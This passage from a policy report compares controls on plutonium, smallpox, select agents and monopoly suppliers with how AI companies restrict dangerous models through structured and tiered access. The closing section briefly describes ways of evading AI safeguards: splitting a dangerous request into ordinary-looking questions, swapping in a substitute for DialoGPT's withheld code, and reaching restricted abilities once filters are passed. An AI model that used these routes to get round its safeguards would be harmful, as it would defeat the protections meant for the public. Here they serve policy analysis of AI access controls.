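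*Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)* explains that Congress passed a new Act in 1954 to create a self-supporting, competitive industry. Companies could own reactors and use fissionable material with a license from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), but the government still owned the material. A note in the U.S. Code records that Congress repealed the clause requiring government ownership in 1964. Companies could then own their fuel, and after a transition period power companies had to own it.

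| Period | Who could own reactors | Who owned the material | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–1954 | The government | The government | Ownership and secrecy |
| 1954–1964 | Licensed companies too | The government | Licences and government title |
| From 1964 | Licensed companies too | Licensed companies too | Licences, inspection and accounting |

Until the 1990s, the government kept its monopoly on enrichment, the process that raises the share of uranium able to sustain a chain reaction. From 1969, it enriched customers' own uranium as a service, so it no longer owned the material but still controlled the production step that was hardest to copy.

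The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) at first expected companies to guard their nuclear material because they had to pay for anything they lost. But the payment was based on the material's value, not the harm it could do in a bomb. In 1965 the AEC could not account for around 90 kg of highly enriched uranium at a private fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania. Some of it had probably ended up in waste, pipes and floors. Investigators also suspected theft but never proved it. The AEC then tightened its accounting rules, and regulators later required armed guards and alarms at sites with large quantities of material.

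Private owners did not bear the full risk of an accident either. Insurers would not cover a major reactor disaster, so in 1957 Congress capped total damages at $560 million, most of which the government would pay. The AEC also had to promote nuclear power while regulating it, much as China's tobacco administration both regulates and sells cigarettes. In 1974 Congress separated the two jobs and gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

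### One owner for the whole world

In 1946 American officials also proposed an international monopoly. Their plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, is named after Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer shaped much of it. He and his colleagues saw that making reactor fuel involves many of the same steps as making bombs. An inspector at a national enrichment plant would have to judge what the government intended, and the government could change its mind after the inspector left.

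They therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium mines and run every plant that made fissionable material in dangerous quantities. Countries could still do safer work, such as medical research. Cheating would be much easier to recognise, because any enrichment plant not run by the Authority would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that no government could gain a decisive lead by seizing the ones on its territory.

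One part of the plan resembled Sweden's treatment of industrial alcohol. Oppenheimer's group hoped to "denature" nuclear fuel by mixing in other isotopes (variants of the same element) that would make it unsuitable for bombs. This barrier would have been much weaker than they hoped, because a country with an enrichment plant can separate the uranium isotopes again, and even plutonium from ordinary power reactors can be made to explode.

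President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added that no country should have a veto over the punishment of violators, and that the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs before agreeing on controls. He also insisted on keeping the veto. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent.

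Each proposed order of steps left one side exposed. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to foreign surveyors while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs with no way to check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Baruch's position on the veto made agreement harder but probably did not decide the outcome, because Stalin already had a bomb programme and was unlikely to let foreigners run Soviet uranium mines. Countries in a shared international AI project would also have to agree on who gives up what first.

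### Counting plutonium

The system that followed left nuclear plants under national control and relied on the kind of inspection that Oppenheimer's group distrusted. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the IAEA check their nuclear material.

The checks are much less complete in countries that have nuclear weapons. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency drew conclusions only about selected facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, the UK and the US). In India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, the agency's conclusions covered only the specific material and facilities under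 safeguards.

The inspectors' basic method is material accounting, which works like a shop's stocktake. Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg and ships out 790 kg, so it should have 210 kg left. If the inspectors measure only 205 kg, the missing 5 kg is called "material unaccounted for".

The IAEA compares such gaps with a "significant quantity", the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, gives the agency's figures as 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for highly enriched uranium. These include an allowance for material lost in manufacturing, so a bomb can contain less. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

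The 5 kg gap is less than a significant quantity, and it may be only measurement error, because plutonium in liquids and powders is hard to measure exactly. If the standard error of the balance is 1% of the 800 kg received, or 8 kg, a gap of 5 kg is ordinary. Suppose the inspectors raise an alarm only when the gap exceeds 13.2 kg, which keeps false alarms to 5%. Someone who took 8 kg would then set off the alarm only about 26% of the time. To catch that theft 95% of the time while keeping false alarms at 5%, the inspectors would have to reduce the standard error to about 2.4 kg.

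They could also check more often. The plant receives about 67 kg a month, so with the same 1% error, a monthly balance would have a standard error of 0.67 kg and an alarm level of 1.1 kg. The theft of 8 kg in one month would almost certainly set off the alarm, but a thief who took 0.67 kg every month would stay below the alarm level in most months and have 8 kg by the end of the year. Adding up the monthly gaps would help, but a scale that always reads slightly low would produce the same pattern.

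For this reason inspectors also use cameras and tamper-evident seals, which can show that someone has moved material even if the measurements can't. An ordinary power reactor is easier to check because inspectors can count its fuel assemblies, which are large and have serial numbers.

Material accounting can't detect material that a government never declares. Iraq had joined the treaty, and its declared material passed inspection during the 1980s while the government secretly worked on enriching uranium for a bomb. Inspectors uncovered the full programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then obtained wider powers, including access to more sites, but only in countries that agree to them. Oppenheimer's group was right that inspecting declared plants would not be enough, although their alternative required much more trust between governments than existed in 1946.

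### Smallpox at two sites

Smallpox spread naturally for the last time in 1977. Dozens of laboratories still had the virus, and WHO was persuading them to destroy their stocks or hand them over. In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, caught smallpox. She worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. She died the following month. Her mother also caught the disease but survived.

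An official inquiry concluded that the virus had come from the laboratory, probably through a duct. A court later found the evidence for that route unconvincing, and nobody has established how Parker caught it. WHO had already told the laboratory that it fell short of the required standard. The laboratory was due to stop smallpox work at the end of the year and was reportedly hurrying to finish its research. Having fewer laboratories hold a dangerous pathogen reduces the risk in the long run, but a closing date can make a substandard laboratory more dangerous before it stops work.

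By the mid-1980s only two official collections remained, and they are still the only ones. WHO identifies them as the State Research Centre for Virology and Biotechnology (VECTOR) near Novosibirsk in Russia and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta.

Researchers at either site need approval from a scientific subcommittee to work with the live virus. An expert committee oversees all such research and the inspections of both sites, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. The 2020–2023 programme included reading the genomes of stored samples and improving diagnostic tests, according to a WHO presentation. Other laboratories may obtain pieces of the virus's DNA only under WHO's rules.

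Governments have argued for decades about whether to destroy the last stocks of smallpox virus. Those in favour of keeping them say scientists need live virus to develop tests and treatments in case the disease returns. Opponents reply that it could return from the stocks themselves. In 2024 WHO's member states endorsed keeping the virus and planned another review for 2029 or sooner. The United States has since left WHO, so the arrangement now relies on the cooperation of a country outside the organisation.

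The two collections may not contain all the smallpox virus in the world. In July 2014, government scientists clearing out a storage room in Bethesda, Maryland, found six sealed vials of it, apparently from the 1950s. The CDC grew live virus from two of them and destroyed all six the next year. Nobody had ever put the vials on a list, so no inspector had noticed they were missing. Forgotten stocks of other pathogens turn up too. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*, a summary of a government notice, reports at least 100 discoveries since 2003 at American facilities that weren't registered to hold them.

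Scientists may also be able to make the smallpox virus without a stored sample. Canadian researchers announced in 2017 that they had built horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by mail. WHO's smallpox committee noted in 2021 that one country's scientists had rebuilt the COVID-19 virus from its published genetic sequence before the country reported its first case. The smallpox sequence has been public since the 1990s. Smallpox would be much harder to build because its genome is about six times as long as the COVID-19 virus's, but guarding the two stored stocks would not stop someone who was able to build it.

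### The Federal Select Agent Program

For most other dangerous pathogens, the United States licenses many holders. The Federal Select Agent Program covers pathogens and toxins ("select agents") that could severely threaten people, animals or crops, including anthrax, Ebola and ricin. At the end of 2024 it had 230 registered institutions, down from 291 in 2015. Just over half were registered for the "Tier 1" agents, which carry the greatest risk of deliberate misuse.

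An institution that wants to join the Federal Select Agent Program must describe its building, the agents it wants, its planned work and everyone who will have access, according to the program's 2024 annual report. Inspectors visit before it receives a certificate, which it must normally renew at least every three years. Approval can take years, as with one application that arrived in 2019 and was approved in 2024. An institution also needs permission to transfer an agent or to carry out a few types of especially risky experiment, such as making certain agents resistant to drugs.

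The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) checks each person's records for legal grounds to refuse access, such as a serious criminal conviction, unlawful drug use or being in the country illegally. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. During the year the programme approved 4,210 applications and refused 18 people, about 0.4% of decisions. Four of the 18 appealed, and all lost. The low refusal rate could mean that dangerous people don't apply, or that a records check can't identify them.

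The programme carried out 196 inspections in 2024, some of them unannounced, and suspended or revoked no registrations. It received no reports of theft, nine of losses and 273 of releases. One institution found its missing material after reporting it, and the programme attributed the other eight losses to record-keeping errors, such as staff using up a sample without updating the inventory. That explanation is probably right, but a stolen sample can look the same in an inventory as one that was used up and not recorded.

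A "release" can be a small accident, such as a needle injury, an animal bite or a spill outside a safety cabinet. None of the releases in 2024 made anyone ill. Laboratories outside the programme reported 190 of the 273 releases and accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment. Many of these laboratories test samples from sick people and animals, so their staff may be exposed to a dangerous pathogen before they know what it is, and registering every research laboratory would not prevent that.

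The programme says that since it began in 2003, select agent work in regulated laboratories has not killed any laboratory worker or made any member of the public ill. This is a good record, but it relies heavily on what institutions report about themselves. Future counts will also be hard to compare with earlier ones because the government took three species of *Brucella* bacteria off the list in January 2025, according to the Federal Register (2024). CDC-supervised institutions had registered these species more often than any other agents.

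### Insiders

In autumn 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had spent years developing anthrax vaccines at an Army laboratory in Maryland. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the spores having come from a flask in his care, but that the science alone could not prove it.

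If the FBI was right, the attacker was one of the people the government trusted most with anthrax. Congress responded in 2002 by requiring registration and records checks for everyone with access to select agents, but these measures would not have stopped Ivins, who had no criminal conviction and kept his access for years under the new rules. Psychiatrists who later reviewed his medical records said his history should have disqualified him. The Army could have found much of that history, but nobody had followed it up.

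Counting stocks of pathogens would not have helped much either, because someone can take a few drops from a flask of bacteria without visibly changing it, then grow as much as they like. A plutonium thief has to take several kilograms to make a bomb, and accountants have a chance of noticing that much missing.

Since 2012, laboratories with Tier 1 agents have had to assess whether each person is suitable and keep watching for signs of trouble. Continued monitoring could catch someone whose behaviour changes after the records check, but it depends on colleagues reporting one another and may discourage scientists from seeking psychiatric help. Requiring two people to be present would make a secret theft harder, but it takes staff time and fails if both are involved.

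Insiders may also break the rules without meaning to hurt anyone. In June 2026 prosecutors charged two scientists from a government laboratory in Montana with smuggling deactivated mpox virus from Africa and lying about it (ABC News, *Scientists charged with bringing deactivated mpox virus into US, lying to authorities*, 2026). A search at Detroit airport, where federal agents confiscated 113 vials, led to the charges. Drew reports in *Two NIH scientists in Montana charged with 'smuggling' virus* that the FBI tested 20 of the vials, found mpox DNA in 17 and judged the samples non-infectious. These are allegations, but they concern people whose job was to study the virus.

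### Physical, scarce and countable

Plutonium is unusually well suited to this kind of control because it is a scarce physical material that can be counted. Pathogens are physical too, but most aren't scarce, and none can be counted in the same way.

| Good | Is it scarce? | Does counting reveal a theft? |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | Yes, since making it takes a reactor and a plant to extract it | Often, if the amount exceeds the measurement error |
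| Smallpox virus | Yes, unless someone synthesises it or finds a forgotten vial | Only if a whole vial disappears |
| Anthrax bacteria | No, since they occur naturally in soil and livestock | Only if a whole vial disappears |

State ownership works only if the state can acquire nearly all of the good. The US government could do this with plutonium in 1946 because it had made all the plutonium in the country. WHO came close with smallpox because the disease no longer occurred in nature, but nobody could own all the world's anthrax. Material accounting also requires that the good doesn't multiply and that theft reduces the stock. The weights of an AI model meet neither condition, because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place.

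Licensing, staff vetting and safety inspections can make a known holder more careful even if the material or pathogen exists elsewhere, but they do nothing about people who never apply for a licence.

Controls on equipment can reach some of those people, if governments apply them consistently. *Watchdog Report Requested by E&C Leaders Finds Disposal of High-Risk Laboratory Equipment*, from the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in October 2026, described an official audit which found that US agencies had sold surplus export-controlled laboratory equipment to apparent resellers between fiscal years 2022 and 2025.

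A government can also control what researchers do, whichever pathogen they use. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* describes a new American policy of judging high-risk research by its possible consequences rather than by a limited list of pathogens. This could cover a dangerous new virus that is not yet on any list. But reviewers would have to predict the result of an experiment, which is much harder than checking a list. The policy also works through federal funding, so it has less control over privately funded laboratories.

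## What does dependence on one supplier cost?

The Federal Select Agent Program oversees many institutions, so it can close a careless laboratory without ending American research on anthrax. But when a regulator oversees only one supplier, closing it cuts off legitimate users. A sole supplier can also provide a poor product for decades, make mistakes that no competitor exposes, or lose most of the market to smugglers.

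### Poor supply: cannabis for research

From 1968 until 2021, the University of Mississippi was the only American institution with a federal licence to grow cannabis for research. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) issued the licence, and the National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA), a federal research agency, paid for the crop. According to DEA (2021), the university grew cannabis only for NIDA.

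NORML's *DEA Announces Intent to License Marijuana Growing Applicants* (2021) reports that scientists consistently found federal cannabis inferior and unlike the varieties sold in states where the drug was legal. They could get it only in a form meant for smoking, not as edibles or extracts. NORML campaigns for legal cannabis, but laboratory measurements support part of the complaint. Daniela Vergara and colleagues (2017) found that federal cannabis had less than half as much THC, the main intoxicating compound, as cannabis sold in four American cities. A trial using the weaker product could miss the benefits and harms of what people use.

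The university describes its cannabis as free of contaminants. It grows what NIDA orders, and NIDA bases those orders on what it expects researchers to need (University of Mississippi, *University Awarded New NIDA Contract*, 2023). So NIDA, as the only buyer, was partly responsible for the narrow range, and a second farm filling the same orders might have grown much the same plants.

In August 2016 the DEA announced that it would license more growers. FDA Law Blog's *The Long and Winding Road* (2021) counts 38 applications over the next four years, none of which the DEA had approved. The law already required the DEA to license enough growers for an "adequate and uninterrupted supply" under "adequately competitive conditions", but applicants couldn't get a decision.

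The Congressional Research Service's *Drug Enforcement Administration Set to Increase Registered Marijuana Manufacturers for Research Purposes* suggests that a 2018 Justice Department opinion may have contributed to the delay. The opinion concluded that an international drug treaty required the government to buy the crops and control the wholesale trade itself. MMJDaily's *US*, a trade report, instead emphasises the lawsuits brought for Sue Sisley, a researcher who had first applied in 2016.

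The first two new growers received licences in 2021 and began harvesting, according to Marijuana Moment's *DEA finally breaks federal marijuana grower monopoly*. MMJDaily counts four new licensees, including Sisley's institute. Under the new rules growers can offer different varieties, but the DEA must buy each crop before it reaches other researchers, which moved the monopoly from growing to wholesale. Congress passed a law in 2022 to speed up applications. Mississippi still grows cannabis, and in 2023 it won another five-year contract and a $2 million order.

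A second licensee was therefore a workable remedy, and it could have come much sooner. Imports could have helped too. In 2018 the DEA let a Canadian company, Tilray, supply cannabis capsules for a trial in San Diego.

There are two weaknesses in the best defence of the old arrangement, which is that one farm is easy to guard and a standard crop makes trials easier to compare. NIDA could have kept a standard variety and offered others beside it. The security argument also became weaker as states opened their own cannabis markets, because anyone wanting the drug for other purposes could get it there much more easily than from a research farm.

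### Interrupted supply: anthrax vaccine

The only American plant licensed to make anthrax vaccine belonged to the state of Michigan until 1998. FDA inspectors found faults there in 1996 and 1998. GAO (1999), a summary from Congress's audit office, distinguishes faults in a limited number of batches from more general ones that could make the vaccine unsafe. GAO's *Contract Management* (1999) adds that the plant could have lost its licence over the problems the FDA cited in 1997.

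Production stopped in early 1998, and Michigan sold the plant to a private company, BioPort. BioPort also failed inspections, so replacing a public owner with a private one did not solve the problem.

The US Defense Department had just begun a programme to vaccinate all 2.4 million soldiers and reservists. Because it couldn't buy a licensed vaccine from anyone else, it could only pay for renovations, ration the remaining doses and wait. It was also in a poor position to bargain, and in 1999 it agreed to more than double the price of each dose. Mother Jones' *A Biodefense Boondoggle* (2002) reports that by early 2002 the department had paid BioPort more than $130 million, even though the FDA would not let the company ship vaccine. By then the department had also cut the programme back to the people at greatest risk.

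When the anthrax letters arrived in autumn 2001, BioPort was still waiting for permission to ship its anthrax vaccine. GAO's *Anthrax Vaccine* (2001) confirmed that no other American plant could make it. Doctors could still give antibiotics to people who had been exposed. The FDA approved the renovated plant in January 2002, four years after production had stopped.

An independent regulator was valuable here because the FDA withheld a doubtful vaccine that another part of the government badly wanted, but the FDA could not produce a better one. Gelfand (2002), in *Ensuring A Consistent Supply of Anthrax Vaccine*, blames the FDA, the Defense Department and BioPort for failing to plan for the approval process. BioPort disputed that there was a serious shortage. According to Brickley, in *National anthrax vaccination urged*, the company said it could supply enough for mass vaccination, which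 it was then lobbying Congress to support.

A second manufacturer would have been expensive. Anthrax bacteria form spores that survive for years, so American rules required a plant used only for spore-forming organisms. Few companies would build one for such a small market. Britain made its own anthrax vaccine, but the FDA had not licensed it, and using it as a reserve would have required tests and paperwork before the emergency.

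After the 2001 attacks, the government tried to add a supplier by hiring a small company, VaxGen, to develop a newer vaccine and deliver 25 million doses within two years. GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007) records that the government ended the contract in December 2006, after VaxGen missed an important deadline. GAO judged the timetable unrealistic even for a larger manufacturer. VaxGen lacked expertise and money, and nobody knew at the start what data the FDA would require before allowing emergency use. BioPort, by then called Emergent BioSolutions, bought VaxGen's vaccine in 2008.

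A reserve stock is simpler than a reserve supplier, but vaccine expires. CIDRAP News' *GAO critiques anthrax vaccine procurement, management* (2007) reports that expiring doses could cost the government $100 million a year. Better management can avoid much of this waste. Suppose the armed forces use 1 million doses a year and each dose lasts four years. If the government stores 3 million doses separately, it must throw away an average of 750,000 a year. If it puts every new dose into the store and gives soldiers the oldest ones, each dose is used after three years and none expires. Those 3 million doses would still cover a three-year stoppage, but they would have run out before BioPort's plant reopened unless the Defense Department had also rationed them.

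### Unnoticed errors: Norsk Tipping

Norsk Tipping's registered play and loss limits are among the better arguments for a gambling monopoly, but its software has been much less impressive. Norway's gambling regulator, Lotteritilsynet, fined the company five times between September 2024 and October 2025 for the errors below.

| Error | Fine (million kroner) |
|---|---|
| A casino customer received a payout above the legal maximum | 4.5, cut to 2.5 on appeal |
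| iPhone and iPad users could not bar themselves from gambling for four months in 2024 | 36 |
| Extra lottery draws favoured syndicates for about ten years | 46 |
| A special Lotto draw in April 2025 left out 16,968 customers | 25 |
| About 47,000 winners saw prizes 10,000 times too large in June 2025 | 10 |

The ten-year error gave syndicates, groups that share lottery tickets, too many chances in the extra draw. If ten people bought ten lines together, they should have had ten chances between them, but the system gave each member ten, making 100. According to Lotteritilsynet's *Vedtak om ilegging av overtredelsesgebyr* (2025), the August decision to fine Norsk Tipping, syndicates accounted for 6.9% of Eurojackpot stakes in 2024 and 37.9% of the winners of its extra Norwegian prize. Norsk Tipping had noticed an unusual number of syndicate winners in November 2024. It received a specific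 warning on 24 January 2025 but held two more faulty draws before it investigated.

The company then assured the regulator that it had fixed the same fault in Lotto in time for the April draw. Gaming Intelligence's *Norsk Tipping facing NOK25 million fine over Lotto draw error* reports that Lotteritilsynet considered stopping the draw but relied on those guarantees. All 52 winners were invalid. In 2026 the customers who had been left out accepted a free draw with 3 million kroner in prizes, according to SBC News' *Norsk Tipping resolves lottery dispute but can Norway’s monopoly ever escape scrutiny?* (2026). The prizes average 177 kroner per customer.

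A single wrong line of code caused the June error. Prize amounts arrived from Germany in euro cents, and Norsk Tipping's software multiplied them by 100 instead of dividing. Lotteritilsynet's October fining decision, *Vedtak om ilegging av overtredelsesgebyr* (2025), describes customers who had won 125 kroner but saw a prize of 1,261,740. The company's chief executive, Tonje Sagstuen, left the day after the error by agreement with the board.

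The fines were small for a company of this size. The regulator's annual report (Lotteritilsynet, *Årsrapport 2025*) puts the four fines for that year's gambling-law cases at 117 million kroner, about 1.5% of the company's 2025 profit of 7,693 million. The regulator could have fined the company up to 10% of its revenue after prizes, but chose lower amounts partly because the company had gained nothing from the errors.

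A fine also affects a state company differently from a private one. Norsk Tipping's owner doesn't keep the profit, most of which goes to sport, culture and voluntary organisations. In Stortinget's *Innst. 216 S (2025–2026)* (2026), a parliamentary committee report, members of three parties objected that fines reduce the money for good causes and so deter the company less. Some wanted the company to pay fines from its operating budget. That could put more pressure on managers, but only if they had to cut costs rather than reduce the surplus.

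The regulator, Lotteritilsynet, was willing to punish Norsk Tipping, but it isn't fully independent. The Culture Ministry oversees the regulator and also votes the state's shares in the company, as Kultur- og likestillingsdepartementet's *Protokoll fra Norsk Tippings generalforsamling 14. april 2026* (2026) shows. Lotteritilsynet's *Ansvarlegheit og kanalisering hos Norsk Tipping og Norsk Rikstoto* (2026) says the regulator also had limited staff time and had to drop a planned inspection of the company's measures against problem gambling to deal with the errors. In every gambling-law case that led to a fine that year, the regulator found that the company had not tested and checked its games properly.

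Independent testing is therefore a more direct remedy than larger fines, and the regulator is preparing rules that would require it. Testers could, for example, run a mock draw and check that each customer's chance of winning matches their stake. Automatically comparing prizes with those published in other Eurojackpot countries would probably have caught the June error.

A second licensee would have been less useful. Even Finland is keeping its monopoly on lotteries. Norway's separate horse-betting operator, Norsk Rikstoto, also had a fault that let 806 customers exceed their loss limits over almost three years. A government can also make companies compete for the sole licence, as Britain did with its National Lottery, where Allwyn replaced Camelot in 2024.

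The Norwegian monopoly survived mainly because its defenders care more about problem gambling than about faulty draws. In Kultur- og likestillingsdepartementet's *Svar på representantforslag 106 S (2025-2026) om å endre rammebetingelsene for bingospill* (2026), the culture minister, Lubna Jaffery, argues that the system protects vulnerable players and has broad political support. Some evidence supports the first claim. In 2025 the national helpline received 422 first-time calls mainly about online casinos. Callers mentioned only foreign casinos in 273 of these, only Norsk Tipping in 15 and both in 110, though call counts don't measure harm. Norsk Tipping also estimates that its share of the online casino market had grown to 65% by 2025.

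Another reason, according to Focus Gaming News' *Gambling licensing seen as "most important cultural political issue"*, is that regional authorities generally oppose change because the company funds sport. Sport received about 4.1 billion kroner from the company's 2025 results. The right-wing Progress Party, which won 48 seats in the 2025 election, wants private licences, but Norway's other main parties still defend the monopoly. Some Conservatives proposed adding private licences to their party's programme, but the party rejected the proposal.

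Lotteritilsynet accepts that the 2025 errors had no demonstrable effect on the company's protections for gamblers, but warns that poor technical foundations will eventually damage them. It is also worried about Norsk Tipping's online casino, whose customer numbers have doubled to 400,000 in about five years. In June 2026 it ordered the company to correct a breach of the rules on preventing gambling harm. If the company misses the November deadline, the order, Lotteritilsynet's *Vedtak med pålegg om retting og tvangsmulkt* (2026), sets a penalty of 15,000 kroner a day, which is about one minute of profit at the company's 2025 rate.

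### Evasion: Mexico's army gun shops

Mexico's constitution protects a right to own guns, but federal law restricts who may have them and reserves the most powerful ones for the armed forces. Civilians can buy new guns only from the army. For years the army had one shop, on a military base in Mexico City, and it now has a second near Monterrey. Customers at the Mexico City shop go through months of background checks, and soldiers search them at the entrance.

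The South China Morning Post's *Mexico's only gun store sells 38 firearms a day* reports that the shop sold 38 guns a day, while an estimated 580 were smuggled in from the United States. If both figures are right, the shop supplied about 6% of the total. The University of Arizona's *Arms trafficking between US and Mexico* (2021) gives a higher estimate of more than 2.5 million smuggled guns in a decade, or nearly 700 a day. Nobody counts smuggled guns as they cross the border, so both smuggling estimates are uncertain.

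Researchers know more about the guns that Mexican authorities seize. Mexico's defence secretary said that 80% of the more than 23,000 guns seized since late 2024 came from the United States, according to ICIJ's *Arizona gun shop owner is first to face terrorism-related charges* (2026). A trace uses the serial number to follow a gun from its maker to its first retail buyer. The Conversation's *Mexican drug cartels use hundreds of thousands of guns* describes two weapons used in a cartel ambush. Investigators traced a machine gun to a lawful purchase in Oregon and a heavy rifle to a Texas shop that had sold it years before. The traces do not show who carried either weapon over the border or how many owners it had in between.

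Tracing figures can also mislead if the police choose which guns to trace. Suppose they seize 1,000 guns and send 500 to the United States for tracing, and officials there identify 400 as American. The American share of the traced guns is 80%, but the share of all 1,000 could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, depending on how many of the untraced guns are American. Seized guns may not represent all the guns in criminal hands either. These limits make the exact percentage doubtful, but they give little reason to doubt that guns are smuggled on a large scale.

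More army shops would help lawful buyers who live far from the existing ones, and a second, private licensee might serve them even better. Fox News' *The loneliest gun store in Mexico* reports that annual sales at the Mexico City shop rose from 549 in 2000 to 10,115 in 2015, as people grew more worried about their safety. But neither kind of shop would attract a cartel that could not pass the checks and wants weapons civilians cannot legally buy. Relaxing the checks enough to compete with smugglers would defeat the purpose of having them.

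Independent oversight could reduce a different problem, the diversion of guns that the Mexican army imports for the police. In 2014, police in the state of Guerrero had German G36 rifles during the attack in which 43 students disappeared. The German export licences had excluded Guerrero, but the army had supplied the rifles there.

Defenders of Mexico's system say its strict rules cannot work properly beside a country with tens of thousands of gun dealers. The American gun industry replies that Mexico should prosecute its own criminals and corrupt officials instead of blaming lawful sellers. Both problems can exist at once, but Mexico can do little by itself about gun sales in US states such as Arizona.

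Cooperation with the United States is therefore the most relevant remedy. In 2022 the United States made it a specific federal crime to buy a gun for someone who may not lawfully have one, with sentences of up to 25 years in the most serious cases. Mexico has also sued in American courts. The US Supreme Court rejected its case against gun manufacturers in 2025, but Mexico had separately sued five Arizona shops, saying their guns were among those its authorities recovered most often (Mexico News Daily, *Having lost its suit against U.S. gun manufacturers*). In 2026 American prosecutors charged an Arizona shop owner with terrorism-related offences for allegedly selling high-calibre weapons meant for Mexican cartels, the first such charges against a gun dealer.

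## How do AI companies restrict access to their most dangerous models, and does it hold?

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can check every request, refuse it and close the customer's account. The Mexican army's gun shop has less control, because soldiers can search customers at the door but can't follow a gun after it is sold. The AI company's control is most useful while nobody else offers a comparable model without these checks.

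### Using a model without holding a copy

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued that AI developers focused too much on whether to publish their models. Developers can let people use a model without giving them a file they could copy. Shevlane compared this to a keycard that opens only some rooms of a building.

Publishing part of a model doesn't work nearly as well. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they released it without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users couldn't use the chatbot without that code, but they could find a substitute online that gave them full use of it.

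Shevlane distinguishes use controls from modification and reproduction controls. Use controls determine who may use a model and for what, through its training or through procedures such as vetting. In OpenAI's early service for its GPT-3 models, for example, approved customers could extract keywords from a text but not write spam, and OpenAI decided case by case whether they could generate social media posts. Modification and reproduction controls stop a user from altering the model or building another one without the use controls.

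Today's companies use the same methods but vary them by customer. They check a customer's identity and employer, then use the result to decide how dangerous the work they allow can be. Filters screen the customer's requests and the model's answers.

### How a tiered scheme would treat a virologist

Suppose a virologist asks a model which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Vaccine designers need to know this, but the answer could also help someone make a virus that escapes the immune system. Wybitul (2025) uses this example in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, a paper for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, to show why a filter that only reads the text will often make mistakes. Blocking the question would hinder vaccine design, but allowing it would let an attacker split an obviously dangerous request into a series of ordinary-looking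 questions like this one.

Wybitul proposes sorting sensitive answers into categories and setting the verification users need for each. In his example, users need no verification for basic biology, an identity check for instructions on the gene-editing method CRISPR, and a biosafety certificate for answers about viral surface proteins.

When the virologist asks her question, the system identifies its category, finds no certificate on her account and stops to show her which one she needs. She submits the certificate she already has for her laboratory work, asks again and gets an answer. A student who had shown only a passport could get the CRISPR instructions but not this answer. If the category was unclear, the system could generate the answer but keep a fuller record and hold the answer for a further safety check.

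An identity check costs less than $2 per user. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system requiring proof for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of requests. That is an average across all users, so a working virologist might still face a check every day. But if a company requires proof only for requests it would otherwise have refused, no user loses access they already had.

The scheme would create a record linking named scientists to sensitive questions. It could also exclude researchers in countries that don't issue suitable certificates, unless someone reviewed their cases by hand. A certificate also doesn't show what its holder intends. If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, the sender was a government scientist who would have passed the checks.

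### Project Glasswing

The first large restricted release was in computer security. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic said it had no plans to make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

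Anthropic gave the model to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, to find and fix flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received it. Anthropic offered the whole group up to $100 million in free use.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), organisations qualified if a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO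 also got access.

A week later, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which went to vetted users, but had different safeguards. VKTR explains that Fable 5 rerouted some sensitive requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

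This arrangement makes little difference to most users. On a set of scientific research tasks, the later versions Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 scored 74.6% and 75.3%, a gap that Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes to tasks where the safeguards intervened. But under this arrangement, a user who got past the safeguards would reach the restricted abilities. Wybitul considers separate models more secure, because the public one lacks the dangerous knowledge, but he thinks training and maintaining dozens of them would be impractical.

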